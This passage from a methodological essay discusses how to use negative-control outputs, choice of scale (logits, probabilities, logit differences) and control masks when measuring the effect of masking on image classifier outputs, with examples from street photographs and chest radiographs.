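For classifiers with hundreds of labels, a researcher can instead use a method by Schuemie and colleagues, which Bots and colleagues describe. It uses a large set of negative controls to estimate how far results stray from zero when there is no true effect, then compares the result of interest with that distribution. The individual controls don't have to match the target, but the set as a whole has to represent the biases that affect it. The original study used 37 controls in one example and 67 in another, so two controls, such as a bicycle and a bench, are far too few. The method also makes real effects easier to miss.

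### When the control outputs do not move

Even if the bicycle and bench logits had not changed, giving a contrast of 2.4, the rectangle could still have caused a general disturbance. Bots and colleagues give three reasons why a negative control can fail to detect bias: the estimate may be too imprecise, two biases may cancel, or the control may not share enough of the bias that affects the outcome of interest.

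The last two apply directly to masks. The rectangle might lower the bench logit by 0.4 through general disturbance and raise it by 0.4 because it looks like a bench, leaving it unchanged. Or grey rectangles might disturb the dog output but not the bicycle and bench outputs. Imprecision matters mainly when the experimenter averages over many photographs. Penning de Vries and Groenwold point out that even a very precise study can't prove that a control association is exactly zero, and that a small bias in the control may go with a large one in the outcome of interest. If the dog output were twenty times as sensitive as the bench output, a drop of 0.05 in the bench logit would correspond to a general effect of 1.0 on the dog logit.

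Averaging can also hide a disturbance. If the bicycle logit fell by 0.5 and the bench logit rose by 0.5, the average control drop would be zero even though the mask had affected both. Bots and colleagues warn about the same problem in pooling several negative controls. They suggest ranking the controls in advance by how likely each is to meet the assumptions. Experimenters should at least report each control output's drop alongside the average.

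Bots and colleagues also recommend deciding before the analysis what will count as a null result. For a masking experiment, that means choosing the largest drop in the control outputs that would still be too small to matter, given how much more sensitive the target output might be. Epidemiologists often skip such reasoning. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, only 4.3% of which explained why the negative control should share the bias of the variable of interest.

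### What changes when the experimenter sets the mask

Masking differs from the epidemiological case in where the bias comes from. Vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ before anyone gets the vaccine, because health-conscious people are more likely to choose it. With masking, the experimenter can run the same photograph with and without the rectangle, so there is no confounding to remove, and the drop of 2.4 is exactly the effect of this rectangle on this logit.

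The rectangle does more than hide the dog. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) illustrates the same problem with an experiment on coffee and blood pressure. Comparing coffee with no drink measures the combined effect of the caffeine, the other compounds in coffee and the fluid. Comparing coffee with decaffeinated coffee isolates the effect of the caffeine. Assigning the drinks at random would not separate these effects, just as masking a random selection of photographs would not separate the effect of hiding the dog from the rectangle's other effects.

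This also means that the bicycle logit is a negative control outcome for only one part of what the mask does, the removal of the dog. In the strict sense, a negative control outcome is one that the treatment does not affect at all. The mask does affect the bicycle logit, through the general disturbance, and this is why the logit is useful. The subtraction has the same form in both fields because a shared influence moves both outcomes, whether it comes from people's habits before the treatment or from the treatment itself.

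A survey experiment that Hunter and colleagues discuss is closer to masking than the vaccine study is. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey told people that a hypothetical country was or was not a democracy and asked whether they would support using military force against it. But people who read that the country was a democracy also tended to assume that it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and in Europe. The experimenters controlled what people read, but they couldn't change one belief without changing others. So they measured these other beliefs as controls, much as one might read the bicycle and bench logits.

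An experimenter with a classifier can try hundreds of other masks and watch how the outputs respond, whereas epidemiologists can't verify that a control shares the bias of the outcome they are studying. Logits also have no recording errors, which cause serious trouble in epidemiology. In *Negative control exposure studies in the presence of measurement error*, Sanderson, Macdonald-Wallis and Davey Smith (2017) simulated an exposure and a control exposure, neither of which affected the outcome. Both were equally confounded, so subtracting one association from the other should have given zero. When they misrecorded 10% of the control's values, the subtraction gave 0.046, about a third of the original bias of 0.140. They advise against using such a subtraction to estimate the size of an effect.

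Hunter and colleagues are also sceptical of repairing an experiment afterwards. They think controls can reveal a flaw but not fix it, so researchers should use them in a pilot study and then improve the design. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey did this by trying several versions of their survey and finding the one that changed people's other beliefs least. An experimenter could likewise test several fills and choose the one that moves the bicycle and bench logits least, which would leave less to subtract. They would also have to check that the fill removes the dog, because a light blur may not.

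## Choosing the scale: logits, probabilities and competing classes

The subtraction above uses logits, but many masking experiments measure probabilities. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, describes the deletion test, a widely used form of pixel-flipping that records the fall in the target's probability. Switching between logits and probabilities can reverse the result of an output contrast.

Suppose the bicycle logit in the street photograph falls from 2.5 to 1.9, the drop of 0.6 used in the earlier calculation. In a second invented photograph, the dog is closer to the camera. The dog logit falls from 6.0 to 3.6, and the bicycle logit again falls from 2.5 to 1.9.

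| Output | Logit before and after | Logit drop | Probability before and after | Probability drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, street photograph | 3.0 → 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.953 → 0.646 | 0.307 |
| Dog, close-up | 6.0 → 3.6 | 2.4 | 0.998 → 0.973 | 0.024 |
| Bicycle, both photographs | 2.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.924 → 0.870 | 0.054 |

With the bicycle as the only control, both photographs have a contrast of 1.8 in logits. In probabilities, the contrast is 0.253 for the street photograph but −0.030 for the close-up. The probabilities therefore make the dog output in the close-up look less affected than the bicycle output, although the dog logit fell four times as far as the bicycle logit.

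The reversal occurs because the sigmoid is steepest at a logit of 0 and almost flat at very high and very low logits. It is about 28 times as steep at 2.5 as at 6.0, so the size of a drop in probability depends heavily on the starting logit.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. They consider logits the more natural unit for transformers, whose output is a sum of contributions from many components. A component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but not to a probability. The logits of some convolutional networks are also sums of contributions. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) split each logit exactly into contributions from different places in the picture.

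This is a good reason to expect the effects of lost evidence and general disturbance to be closer to additive in logits than in probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee it. The contributions only add at the end of the network, and a grey rectangle also changes the activations in earlier layers.

Probabilities are better for questions about what the classifier will do. Someone who uses the classifier to sort photographs won't notice a fall in probability from 0.998 to 0.973, even if the mask removed a lot of evidence.

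### When classes compete for probability

A class's softmax probability depends on the logits of all the classes. Suppose a classifier gives dog, bicycle and bench logits of 3, 1 and 0. Their softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If a mask lowers only the dog logit, from 3 to 1, the probabilities become 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. The bicycle's probability has more than tripled, although its logit hasn't changed.

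With the bicycle as the control, the contrast in probabilities is

(0.844 − 0.422) − (0.114 − 0.422) = 0.730

Subtracting the bicycle class's gain from the dog class's change adds that gain to the dog's loss. This counts the same change twice, because most of the probability that the dog class lost went to the bicycle class.

Adding controls doesn't solve the problem. Softmax probabilities always sum to 1, so the drops of all K classes sum to 0. If every class except the target serves as a control, the contrast is the target's drop multiplied by K/(K − 1), which is 0.632 here. With 1,000 classes the factor is 1.001, so the controls contribute almost nothing.

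A softmax also cancels any disturbance that shifts every logit equally. If a mask lowers all three logits by 2, to 1, −1 and −2, the probabilities are still 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) shows that such a shift multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The paper adds that two trained networks could therefore produce the same probabilities from very different logits. A drop of 2 in one logit may not reflect any change in the probabilities, because the other logits may have dropped by the same amount.

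With sigmoid outputs, however, the same fall of 2 in every logit would lower three probabilities from 0.953, 0.731 and 0.500 to 0.731, 0.269 and 0.119. Setpal and Liu note that a single sigmoid output is already a contrast, because its logit compares "yes" with "no". An equal fall in every sigmoid logit is therefore a real change in the classifier's answers, which control outputs can reveal.

For small changes, Lerma and Lucas's derivative of the softmax gives

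change in p_t ≈ p_t × (change in z_t − Σ p_k × change in z_k)

where z_k is the logit of class k, p_k is its probability, t is the target and the sum covers all classes. The target's probability therefore tracks its logit relative to a weighted average of all the logits, in which the likeliest classes count most.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, show how much the choice between logits and probabilities can matter. They used photographs in which a bird classifier gave its second choice of species a probability above 0.1. Using heatmaps, they kept only the regions that favoured the second species and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second species' average share of the two species' combined probability was 0.288. It rose to 0.461 when the heatmap explained the second species' logit, and to 0.759 when the heatmap explained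 its softmax probability. The rise was smaller with the logit presumably because many regions that raise one species' logit also raise the other's.

Researchers have not settled on one scale for explaining softmax classifiers. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but suggest logits for methods whose gradients vanish when a probability is close to 1. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the better scale depends on the family of explanation methods.

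### Logit differences and centred logits

A logit difference is the target's logit minus a competing class's logit, so anything that adds the same amount to both cancels. When a mask lowers this difference, the drop equals the target's drop minus the competitor's, which is the output contrast with one control. In the softmax example, the difference between dog and bicycle falls from 2 to 0, which counts the change once.

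Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, made an influential case for measuring the difference between two logits. Activation patching copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another to find out which components matter. In one common test, a sentence mentions John and Mary, then says that John gave a book to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". A component that raises the logits of all names equally will raise Mary's, but it doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. Subtracting John's logit from Mary's cancels this shared increase.

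The choice of measure also affected where the important activity seemed to be. Zhang and Nanda tested how GPT-2 XL recalls facts about a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and compared the effects of patching at the last token and the middle tokens of the subject's name. The effects at the last token were 4.33 times as large as those at the middle tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured in logit difference.

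Logit differences remain common in this field. *Beyond Patching* (2026) calls the change in logit difference the canonical measure for circuit studies of this kind. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) prefers it partly because disabling components can shift probability to unrelated words, which adds noise to probability comparisons. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) subtracts the mean logit of nine alternatives from the target's logit, which has the same form as an output contrast with nine controls.

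The result depends on which competing class the experimenter chooses. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares a logit difference between two names with a measure that adds an unrelated third name. If an intervention also raises the third name's score, it can greatly improve the two-name difference but improve the three-name measure much less. If the experimenter always uses the strongest competing class, masking may change which class that is. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing both outputs before the intervention.

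General damage can also change a logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that if a model strongly favours the wrong answer, any damage that makes its outputs more uniform will look like an improvement. In a masking experiment the target usually starts high, so the same damage would look like lost evidence. Suppose a mask shrinks every logit by 40% and removes no evidence. A dog logit of 6.0 falls to 3.6 and a control logit of 1.5 falls to 0.9. The contrast is 1.8, the same as in the close-up, but here general damage causes all of it. This is one reason to match control outputs to the target on their starting scores.

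Another way to build in a control is to centre the logits by subtracting their mean from each one in every run. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) did this when measuring how much a language model's layers contribute to its answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) explains that centring removes shifts common to all logits, which have no effect on softmax probabilities, but also makes such shifts impossible to measure. This matters little with a softmax, but with sigmoids it removes the general fall that the control outputs could have revealed, so the experimenter should keep the uncentred logits as well.

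Centring uses every label as a control, including the target itself and unsuitable labels such as the leash. With K labels, the drop in the centred target logit is (K − 1)/K times the contrast with all the others. For dog, bicycle and bench in the street photograph, the drop is two-thirds of 1.9, or about 1.27.

### Relative drops, label flips and accuracy

Dividing each drop by the original score is a poor way to compare single logits that start at different levels. A bench logit that falls from 0.2 to −0.2 has dropped by 200%, and a negative starting logit reverses the ratio's sign. The ratio makes more sense for a logit difference, where zero means no preference between two answers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) uses such a ratio, the fraction by which an intervention reduces the original logit difference.

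Relative drops in probability are also misleading for the close-up, where the dog's probability falls by 2.4% of its original value and the bicycle's by 5.9%. Relative drops agree better with logit drops at low probabilities, where a logit drop of 0.6 always cuts the probability by about 45%.

A probability that is already near zero cannot fall much further. Zhang and Nanda looked for components that hurt GPT-2 small's performance on the test with John and Mary. After they changed a name in the sentence, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03, so no component could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a component as harmful if it changed the probability by about −0.027 or more. This missed a known harmful component that scored −0.022, but the logit difference detected it. The problem can affect much of a dataset. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a study of moral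 judgements by language models, the probability of "acceptable" was below 0.1 in 59% of the examples.

Probabilities also have a ceiling. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes a Portuguese request for calendar notifications that a model classified with a probability of 0.9999. Removing any single word left the decision unchanged, which the study attributes to redundant evidence. That may well be right, but the ceiling could also contribute. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to log-odds of about 9.2, and if removing a word lowered them by 2.4, the probability would still be 0.9989. Log-odds would help distinguish a word that had no effect from one whose effect was too small to see in the probability.

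Label flips (changes in the classifier's decision) show whether a mask matters in practice, but they miss any shift that doesn't cross the cut-off, such as the dog logit's fall of 2.4 in the street photograph. A control output can also flip when its logit barely moves, for example from 0.1 to −0.1.

In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (Dadras, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts marked the regions that explained why a label such as "diagonal" or "symmetric" suited a photograph. The researchers then blurred those regions or filled them with the image's mean, and measured both logit drops and flips in a classifier's output.

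| Masked region | Logit drop: blur | Flips: blur | Logit drop: mean fill | Flips: mean fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by experts | 1.02 | 10% | 2.03 | 21% |
| Random, same area | 0.16 | 2% | 0.38 | 3% |
| Whole image | 2.31 | 26% | 4.08 | 76% |

By both measures, the experts' regions mattered much more than random ones, so this finding is fairly secure. The measures differ in how much of the total effect they attribute to those regions. With the mean fill, masking the experts' regions produced half the logit drop of masking the whole image, but only 28% as many flips. Moderate logit drops leave many confident predictions above the cut-off, so those predictions don't flip.

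Accuracy has the same problem, since it changes only when a decision changes. It can also stay the same if masking corrects as many mistakes as it causes. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring which components matter, and think accuracy is better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis.

### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Floors and ceilings are the most obvious cases of a more general problem. In statistics, two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other. An output contrast measures an interaction because it compares the mask's effect on the target output with its effect on the controls.

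Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate the problem with a 100 km drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14, and neither increase is near a floor or ceiling.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which interactions survive a change of scale. Psychologists often measured how likely people were to recall something and drew conclusions about the quality of the information in memory. Loftus showed that if they know only that better information makes recall more likely, they can interpret only crossover interactions, in which the order of the conditions changes. A change of scale can remove or even reverse any other interaction.

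In the street photograph, the dog logit starts above the bicycle logit and ends below it, falling from 3.0 to 0.6 while the bicycle logit falls from 2.5 to 1.9. The dog's fall covers the bicycle's whole range and more, so it is larger on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In the close-up, the dog logit stays above the bicycle logit throughout, and a scale that compresses high values enough, as the sigmoid does, makes the dog's drop the smaller one. A contrast also keeps its sign on every order-preserving scale if the target falls while the control stays still or rises.

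This result covers the sign of the contrast but not its size, and it holds only if all four scores are converted in the same way. A softmax doesn't meet this condition because its denominator changes when the mask changes the logits.

Loftus notes that the problem disappears if researchers know the exact function linking their measurements to the quantity of interest, because they can then convert the data. We know exactly how a sigmoid converts logits to probabilities, but we don't know the scale on which general disturbance affects the target and control outputs equally.

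That assumption can rarely hold on both scales. Suppose general disturbance lowers every logit by 0.6. In the close-up, this would lower the dog's probability by 0.002 and the bicycle's by 0.054, about 27 times as much. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (Roth and Sant'Anna, 2020) proves a general version for difference-in-differences, which assumes that the treated and untreated groups would have changed equally without treatment. This assumption holds on every order-preserving scale essentially only if treatment was as good as random, outcomes would have been stable without it, or the population is a mixture of these two cases. For a single masked photograph, the closest equivalents are outputs with equal starting scores and equal sensitivity, or a mask that causes no general disturbance. Otherwise, the experimenter needs a reason for the chosen scale.

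### Fixing the scale before the experiment

Experimenters should choose the scale before they see the results, or they may pick whichever gives the larger contrast. If the question is about evidence, logits are a sensible choice for sigmoid outputs, and logit differences from preselected controls are a sensible choice for softmax outputs. Probabilities or flips in the decision are more useful for questions about decisions. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several measures before choosing an average logit difference, partly because probabilities compressed the results. A masking experiment could make this comparison on a separate set of pilot photographs.

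A second scale is also worth reporting, along with each output's starting score. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses both logits and probabilities. Logits can show that a component lowers an answer's score even when the answer's probability is already near zero, and probabilities help separate changes in particular answers from shifts across the whole vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures and regard agreement between them as stronger evidence than any one alone. However, agreement can't make up for a control that is much less sensitive than the target.

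The street photograph's contrast is positive in both logits and probabilities, and because of the crossover, no other order-preserving scale would reverse it. For the close-up, the experimenter should report both contrasts, 1.8 in logits and −0.030 in probabilities. They should conclude that the dog output lost more than the bicycle output only if they gave a good reason in advance for measuring the loss in logits.

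## Choosing the control outputs

Experimenters should also choose the control outputs before measuring any drops. A classifier with 80 labels has about 3,000 possible pairs of controls for any target, and someone who has already seen the drops could easily pick a pair that makes the contrast large or small. The five steps below can be finished beforehand because they use only unmasked inputs, their annotations, the training data and the classifier.

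### Step 1: keep the labels that can fall

The first candidates for controls are the labels that score well above their floor on this input. A label's floor is roughly the score it gets when it doesn't apply. Logits have no lower limit, but if a picture contains no bicycle, the bicycle output is already near its floor and a mask may barely change it. An output at its floor would make the general perturbation effect look like zero. Psychological tests that are too hard have the same problem. *The Role of Psychometrics in Individual Differences Research in Cognition* explains that a test with a floor or ceiling effect has low sensitivity to differences between people.

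The experimenter can estimate the floor by running the classifier on about a hundred pictures without a bicycle. If 95% of their bicycle logits are below −3, a bicycle logit of 2.5 is clearly high enough, but one of −2.8 is not.

This step usually removes most labels, because most are absent from any one picture. Absent labels are still useful for detecting evidence that the mask adds. If a grey rectangle looks like a crate, the "crate" output may rise even though the picture contains no crate. The experimenter should report these labels separately, because averaging them with the labels that are present would hide part of the general drop.

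### Step 2: remove labels with evidence under the mask

Many datasets include object outlines or boxes, or marked words for text. The experimenter compares these with the mask and removes every label whose evidence the mask touches. In the street photograph, this removes the "leash" label.

However, an output may rely on parts of the image outside its object's outline. The object-removal test in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* used COCO, a large set of photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object. In 34% of cases, removing some other object left a label's score lower than removing the label's own object did. This count includes tiny differences, so it may exaggerate the problem, but some cases were serious. For instance, the classifier often failed to recognize a keyboard without a monitor nearby. The keyboard output would therefore be a poor control for a mask over the monitor, even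 if the mask didn't touch the keyboard.

### Step 3: remove labels linked to the target

The classifier may have learned to associate a label with the target because the two often appear together in the training data. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measure how much the score for a label b depends on another label z:

dependence of b on z = (average probability of b in pictures with both b and z) / (average probability of b in pictures with b but not z)

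The candidates for z are the labels that appear in at least 20% of b's pictures, or 10% in a fashion dataset. On COCO-Stuff, a version of COCO that also labels backgrounds, the ratio was 1.76 for a cup's dependence on a dining table and 7.36 for a skateboard's dependence on a person.

Swapping b and z can change the ratio. In a masking experiment, b is the possible control and z is the target, because the mask removes evidence for the target. The skateboard output would therefore be a poor control when the mask covers a person, but the person output might still be a good control when the mask covers a skateboard.

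A high ratio doesn't prove dependence, because the two groups of pictures can differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues note that skateboards without people appear from more varied angles, which could also make them harder to recognize. The ratio also varies between models. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, trained their own classifiers and found 18 of the same 20 labels to be the most dependent on COCO-Stuff, but only 10 of 20 on the fashion dataset. Experimenters should therefore calculate the ratio for the classifier they are testing.

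The controls also have to exclude the target's parent and child categories, because evidence for one is usually evidence for the other. *PadChest* (2019), a collection of chest X-rays, arranges its labels in a tree. It has 2,666 studies labelled simply "atelectasis" (a partly or fully collapsed lung), and 6,959 counting subtypes such as "laminar atelectasis".

The classifier's output weights can reveal links that the label names don't. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) writes the logit of label k as

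z_k = w_k · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the set of features that all the outputs share and w_k is the label's own weights. Each output's drop is therefore w_k · (φ(original) − φ(masked)). If two labels have nearly the same weights, almost anything that lowers one logit lowers the other.

Dissimilar weights are weak evidence that two labels are independent. Singh and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only 0.21 between the weights of their 20 most dependent pairs, on a scale where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. The weights also determine how an output responds to general disturbance, so a strict limit on similarity could remove the controls whose sensitivity best matches the target's. It is safer to remove only the labels whose weights are unusually similar to the target's.

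### Step 4: match starting scores and accuracy

The next step is to compare the remaining labels' starting logits with the target's, because a mask that shrinks every logit by the same proportion lowers the higher ones more. In the street photograph, the dog logit starts at 3.0 and the bicycle logit at 2.5. If the bench, which is small and far away, starts at 0.2, the bicycle should rank first as a control and the bench second.

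Accuracy matters because an output that detects its label poorly may rely on weak or accidental evidence, which a disturbance could easily destroy. AUC is a convenient measure of accuracy. It is the probability that a randomly chosen picture with the label scores higher than a randomly chosen one without it.

Matching on both doesn't guarantee equal sensitivity, which is hard to check directly. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* describes an attempt to check it for a verbal and a spatial memory task. The researchers multiplied the variance of each task's scores by their reliability and got 33.36 for the verbal task and 49.25 for the spatial one. They concluded that the tasks were equally sensitive because the difference was not statistically significant. But the second figure is almost 50% higher, and a sample of about 24 people could easily be too small to detect a real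 difference. For outputs, a tolerance set in advance is better, such as a starting logit within 0.5 of the target's.

Matching on a single starting score can also create bias. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* warns that matching groups on their outcomes before treatment reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. The added bias comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose the bicycle output usually scores 1.5 in pictures like this one but scores 2.5 here because of a chance reflection. Almost any change to the picture could bring the score back towards 1.5, and the drop would then overstate the general effect of masking.

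For clinical trials, *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* suggests measuring patients several times before treatment. Rerunning a classifier on an identical picture adds no information, so the experimenter would have to vary the picture in harmless ways, such as shifting the crop a few pixels, and match outputs on their averages across these versions.

### Why the top-scoring label is a risky target

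Regression to the mean is a bigger problem if the experimenter picks the target because it scored highest. Suppose four outputs usually have logits of 2.0 when their objects are present, but chance details in one photograph raise or lower each logit. A mask that covers none of the four objects lowers every logit by 0.5 and also removes the effect of these details.

| Output | Chance part | Logit before | Logit after | Drop |
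|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | +0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| C | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| D | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

If A is the target and the other outputs are controls, the average control drop is 0.17 and the contrast is 1.33, even though the mask hid none of A's object. If D is the target, the contrast is −1.33. The contrasts for the four possible targets average zero, so choosing the target without using the scores would give the right answer on average.

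One such rule is to choose the target by annotation. A person marks the dog in each photograph, and the dog output is the target regardless of its score. The experimenter must then keep the photographs in which the classifier missed the dog, because dropping them would again favour scores that were high by chance. Choosing controls with starting scores close to the target's also helps. With only B as the control, A's contrast falls from 1.33 to 0.5. It stays above zero because every control for the top-scoring label starts lower.

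The same artefact can occur without any chance details. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proves that multiplying every logit by the same number between 0 and 1 always lowers the top class's softmax probability. If the logits in the earlier softmax example (3, 1 and 0) all shrink by 40%, the dog's probability falls from 0.844 to 0.682, while the bicycle's and the bench's rise. Choosing the target by annotation wouldn't prevent this if the annotated object tends to score highest. Matching the controls to the target on starting logits would prevent it, at least approximately, if the experimenter also measures the drops in logits.

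### Step 5: fix the set and the averaging rule

Before running the masked input, the experimenter writes down the controls, their ranking and the rule for combining them. Bots and colleagues also recommend recording whether a control's bias must be the same size as the bias in the outcome of interest, or only have the same direction and a size within some range.

A few good controls are enough. By the earlier formula, going from five to ten lowers the variance of the contrast only from 1.2σ² to 1.1σ², which is too little to justify including doubtful labels. Bots and colleagues think it is unclear whether several negative controls are better than one, since controls that disagree are hard to interpret. With masks, I would still use several where possible, because disagreement is a useful warning that the outputs differ in sensitivity or that one of them lost evidence.

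The averaging rule can matter more than the number of controls. Suppose the target drops by 2.4 and five controls drop by 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.2:

| Amount subtracted | Value | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Mean control drop | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Median control drop | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Largest control drop | 2.2 | 0.2 |

The median protects against one bad control, but not if most of them are bad. With only two controls, it equals the mean. Subtracting the largest drop is the most cautious rule, since a positive result means the target fell further than every control. But noise makes the largest drop tend to grow as controls are added, so a positive result becomes harder to get. If the noise is independent and normal, the largest drop among five equally sensitive controls will on average exceed their true average by about 1.2 standard deviations, and the largest among ten by about 1.5.

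The mean suits a small set of carefully checked controls, and the median suits a larger set with less checking.

### Classifiers with few outputs

A binary classifier, such as the polyp detector, has no independent second output. Even if a softmax gives it two probabilities, one rises by exactly as much as the other falls.

Outputs calculated from other outputs have a similar problem. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) trained a chest X-ray classifier with five outputs for abnormalities and derived a sixth score, "No Finding", as the complement of the other five. If a mask lowers the target's score, "No Finding" tends to rise automatically.

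An experimenter can add outputs by training probes, which are small classifiers that read a network's internal features without changing the network. But a probe may use features that the original classifier ignores, and its sensitivity depends partly on its own training. A probe may also depend heavily on context. *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free* (2026) trained probes for COCO's 80 kinds of object on ten image models, then removed the objects' surroundings. The probes kept between 32% and 66% of their accuracy. Some of the loss may come from the edited images looking unfamiliar, but a bicycle probe could well rely on parts of the street that the mask covers.

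Training extra outputs together with the whole network avoids bolting on a separate probe but, like retraining on masked images, produces a different model.

### Chest radiographs

Chest radiograph classifiers often score many findings at once, which gives many possible control outputs, but the findings are closely linked. Gogineni, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *C²A*, calculated how often five of them occur together in CheXpert's 223,414 training images. The five are atelectasis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), edema (fluid in the lungs), consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

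The table shows how many of the images with each possible control finding also have the target finding:

| Possible control | Target: cardiomegaly | Target: edema | Target: consolidation | Target: atelectasis | Target: effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly | – | 49% | 18% | 30% | 48% |
| Edema | 26% | – | 17% | 30% | 51% |
| Consolidation | 15% | 26% | – | 64% | 54% |
| Atelectasis | 16% | 29% | 41% | – | 54% |
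| Effusion | 17% | 34% | 23% | 37% | – |

If we use the 20% cut-off from Singh and colleagues and exclude every label above it, cardiomegaly has three possible controls, consolidation has two, and edema, atelectasis and effusion have none. If we apply the cut-off in both directions, the only pair left is cardiomegaly and consolidation.

A fixed cut-off is crude because it ignores how common the target is. According to *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images*, effusion appears in 41.3% of CheXpert's frontal images and edema in 27.4%. Effusion would therefore fail the 20% test even with an unrelated finding. Edema occurs with consolidation and atelectasis about as often as expected by chance, but much more often than that with cardiomegaly.

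Base rates also need care, because datasets contain uncertain labels. Gogineni and colleagues count these as positive, whereas *RoentMod*, a project that edits X-rays to expose classifiers' shortcuts, counts them as negative in another large dataset. This choice can change the base rates a lot. The percentages in the table imply that consolidation is 1.2 times as common as cardiomegaly, but in the separate count of frontal images it is only half as common.

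If the comparison were with chance, consolidation and atelectasis could again be controls for edema. But edema often spreads through both lungs, so a mask that covers it would probably cover those findings too. The heart is easier to leave uncovered, but cardiomegaly has the strongest link to edema, which often develops when the heart is enlarged. So none of the other four findings is a clean control for edema.

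Consolidation and cardiomegaly are a better pair, but only 15% of images with consolidation also show cardiomegaly. In the other 85%, the cardiomegaly output would probably fail step 1. In general, a finding that rarely accompanies the target makes a cleaner control but is seldom present. Even when both findings are present, they can overlap. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) reproduces a report of a cloudy area that hides the right border of the heart. A mask over that area would also cover part of the outline needed to judge the heart's size.

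Adding more labels helps only a little. Wang and colleagues later expanded their dataset to 14 findings, but 23% of the images with pneumonia and 48% of those with hernia have no other listed finding. When there is a second finding, it is often related to the first. For example, infiltration often accompanies atelectasis and effusion, and Miao and colleagues found that masses and nodules often occur together.

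Matching controls on accuracy can make the comparison worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' classifiers, infiltration had almost the same AUC as pneumonia (0.661 and 0.658), but both labels can describe the same cloudy patch of lung. AUCs also depend on the source of the labels. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) found that switching between labels from written reports and labels from the images changed both the accuracy estimates and the ranking of the models.

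It may also be impossible to check where the evidence is. Wang and colleagues provide bounding boxes for only eight findings, in 983 images. Radiologists annotated all 15,000 training images in *VinDr-CXR* (2020), but these include only one case of edema and four lung cysts.

Finally, the classifier's design can rule out every control output. Gogineni and colleagues built their classifier to share evidence between findings, so each finding's logit depends partly on the features of all the others. For a classifier like this, or for a target such as edema, the experimenter should report that no clean control output is available and use a control mask instead.

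## Adding a control mask and testing the difference

A control mask is worth adding even when good control outputs are available, because control outputs can't show how sensitive the target output is. If the dog output in the street photograph is twice as sensitive as the controls, 1.0 of its 2.4 drop is general disturbance. Adding more control outputs would never reveal this, because each control's drop depends on that control's own sensitivity. The 2.4 drop does depend on the dog output's sensitivity, but it also includes the effect of the lost evidence. To separate the two, the experimenter has to measure how the dog output responds to a mask that leaves the dog uncovered.

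### The crossed contrast

Suppose the experimenter puts a grey rectangle of the same size on an empty stretch of pavement. The dog logit drops by 0.5, and the bicycle and bench logits drop by an average of 0.4.

| | Mask on the dog | Mask on the pavement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop of the dog output | 2.4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Average drop of the control outputs | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Output contrast | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

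The crossed contrast is the output contrast under the target mask minus the output contrast under the control mask:

(2.4 − 0.5) − (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.8

In the additive model, let g be the disturbance from the target mask and g′ the disturbance from the control mask. If the control mask hides no evidence, then apart from noise

crossed contrast = e_t − ē + (s_t − s̄) × (g − g′)

The error from unequal sensitivity is now the product of two differences, one in how sensitive the outputs are and one in how much the masks disturb the classifier. It is zero if either difference is zero, and small if both are small.

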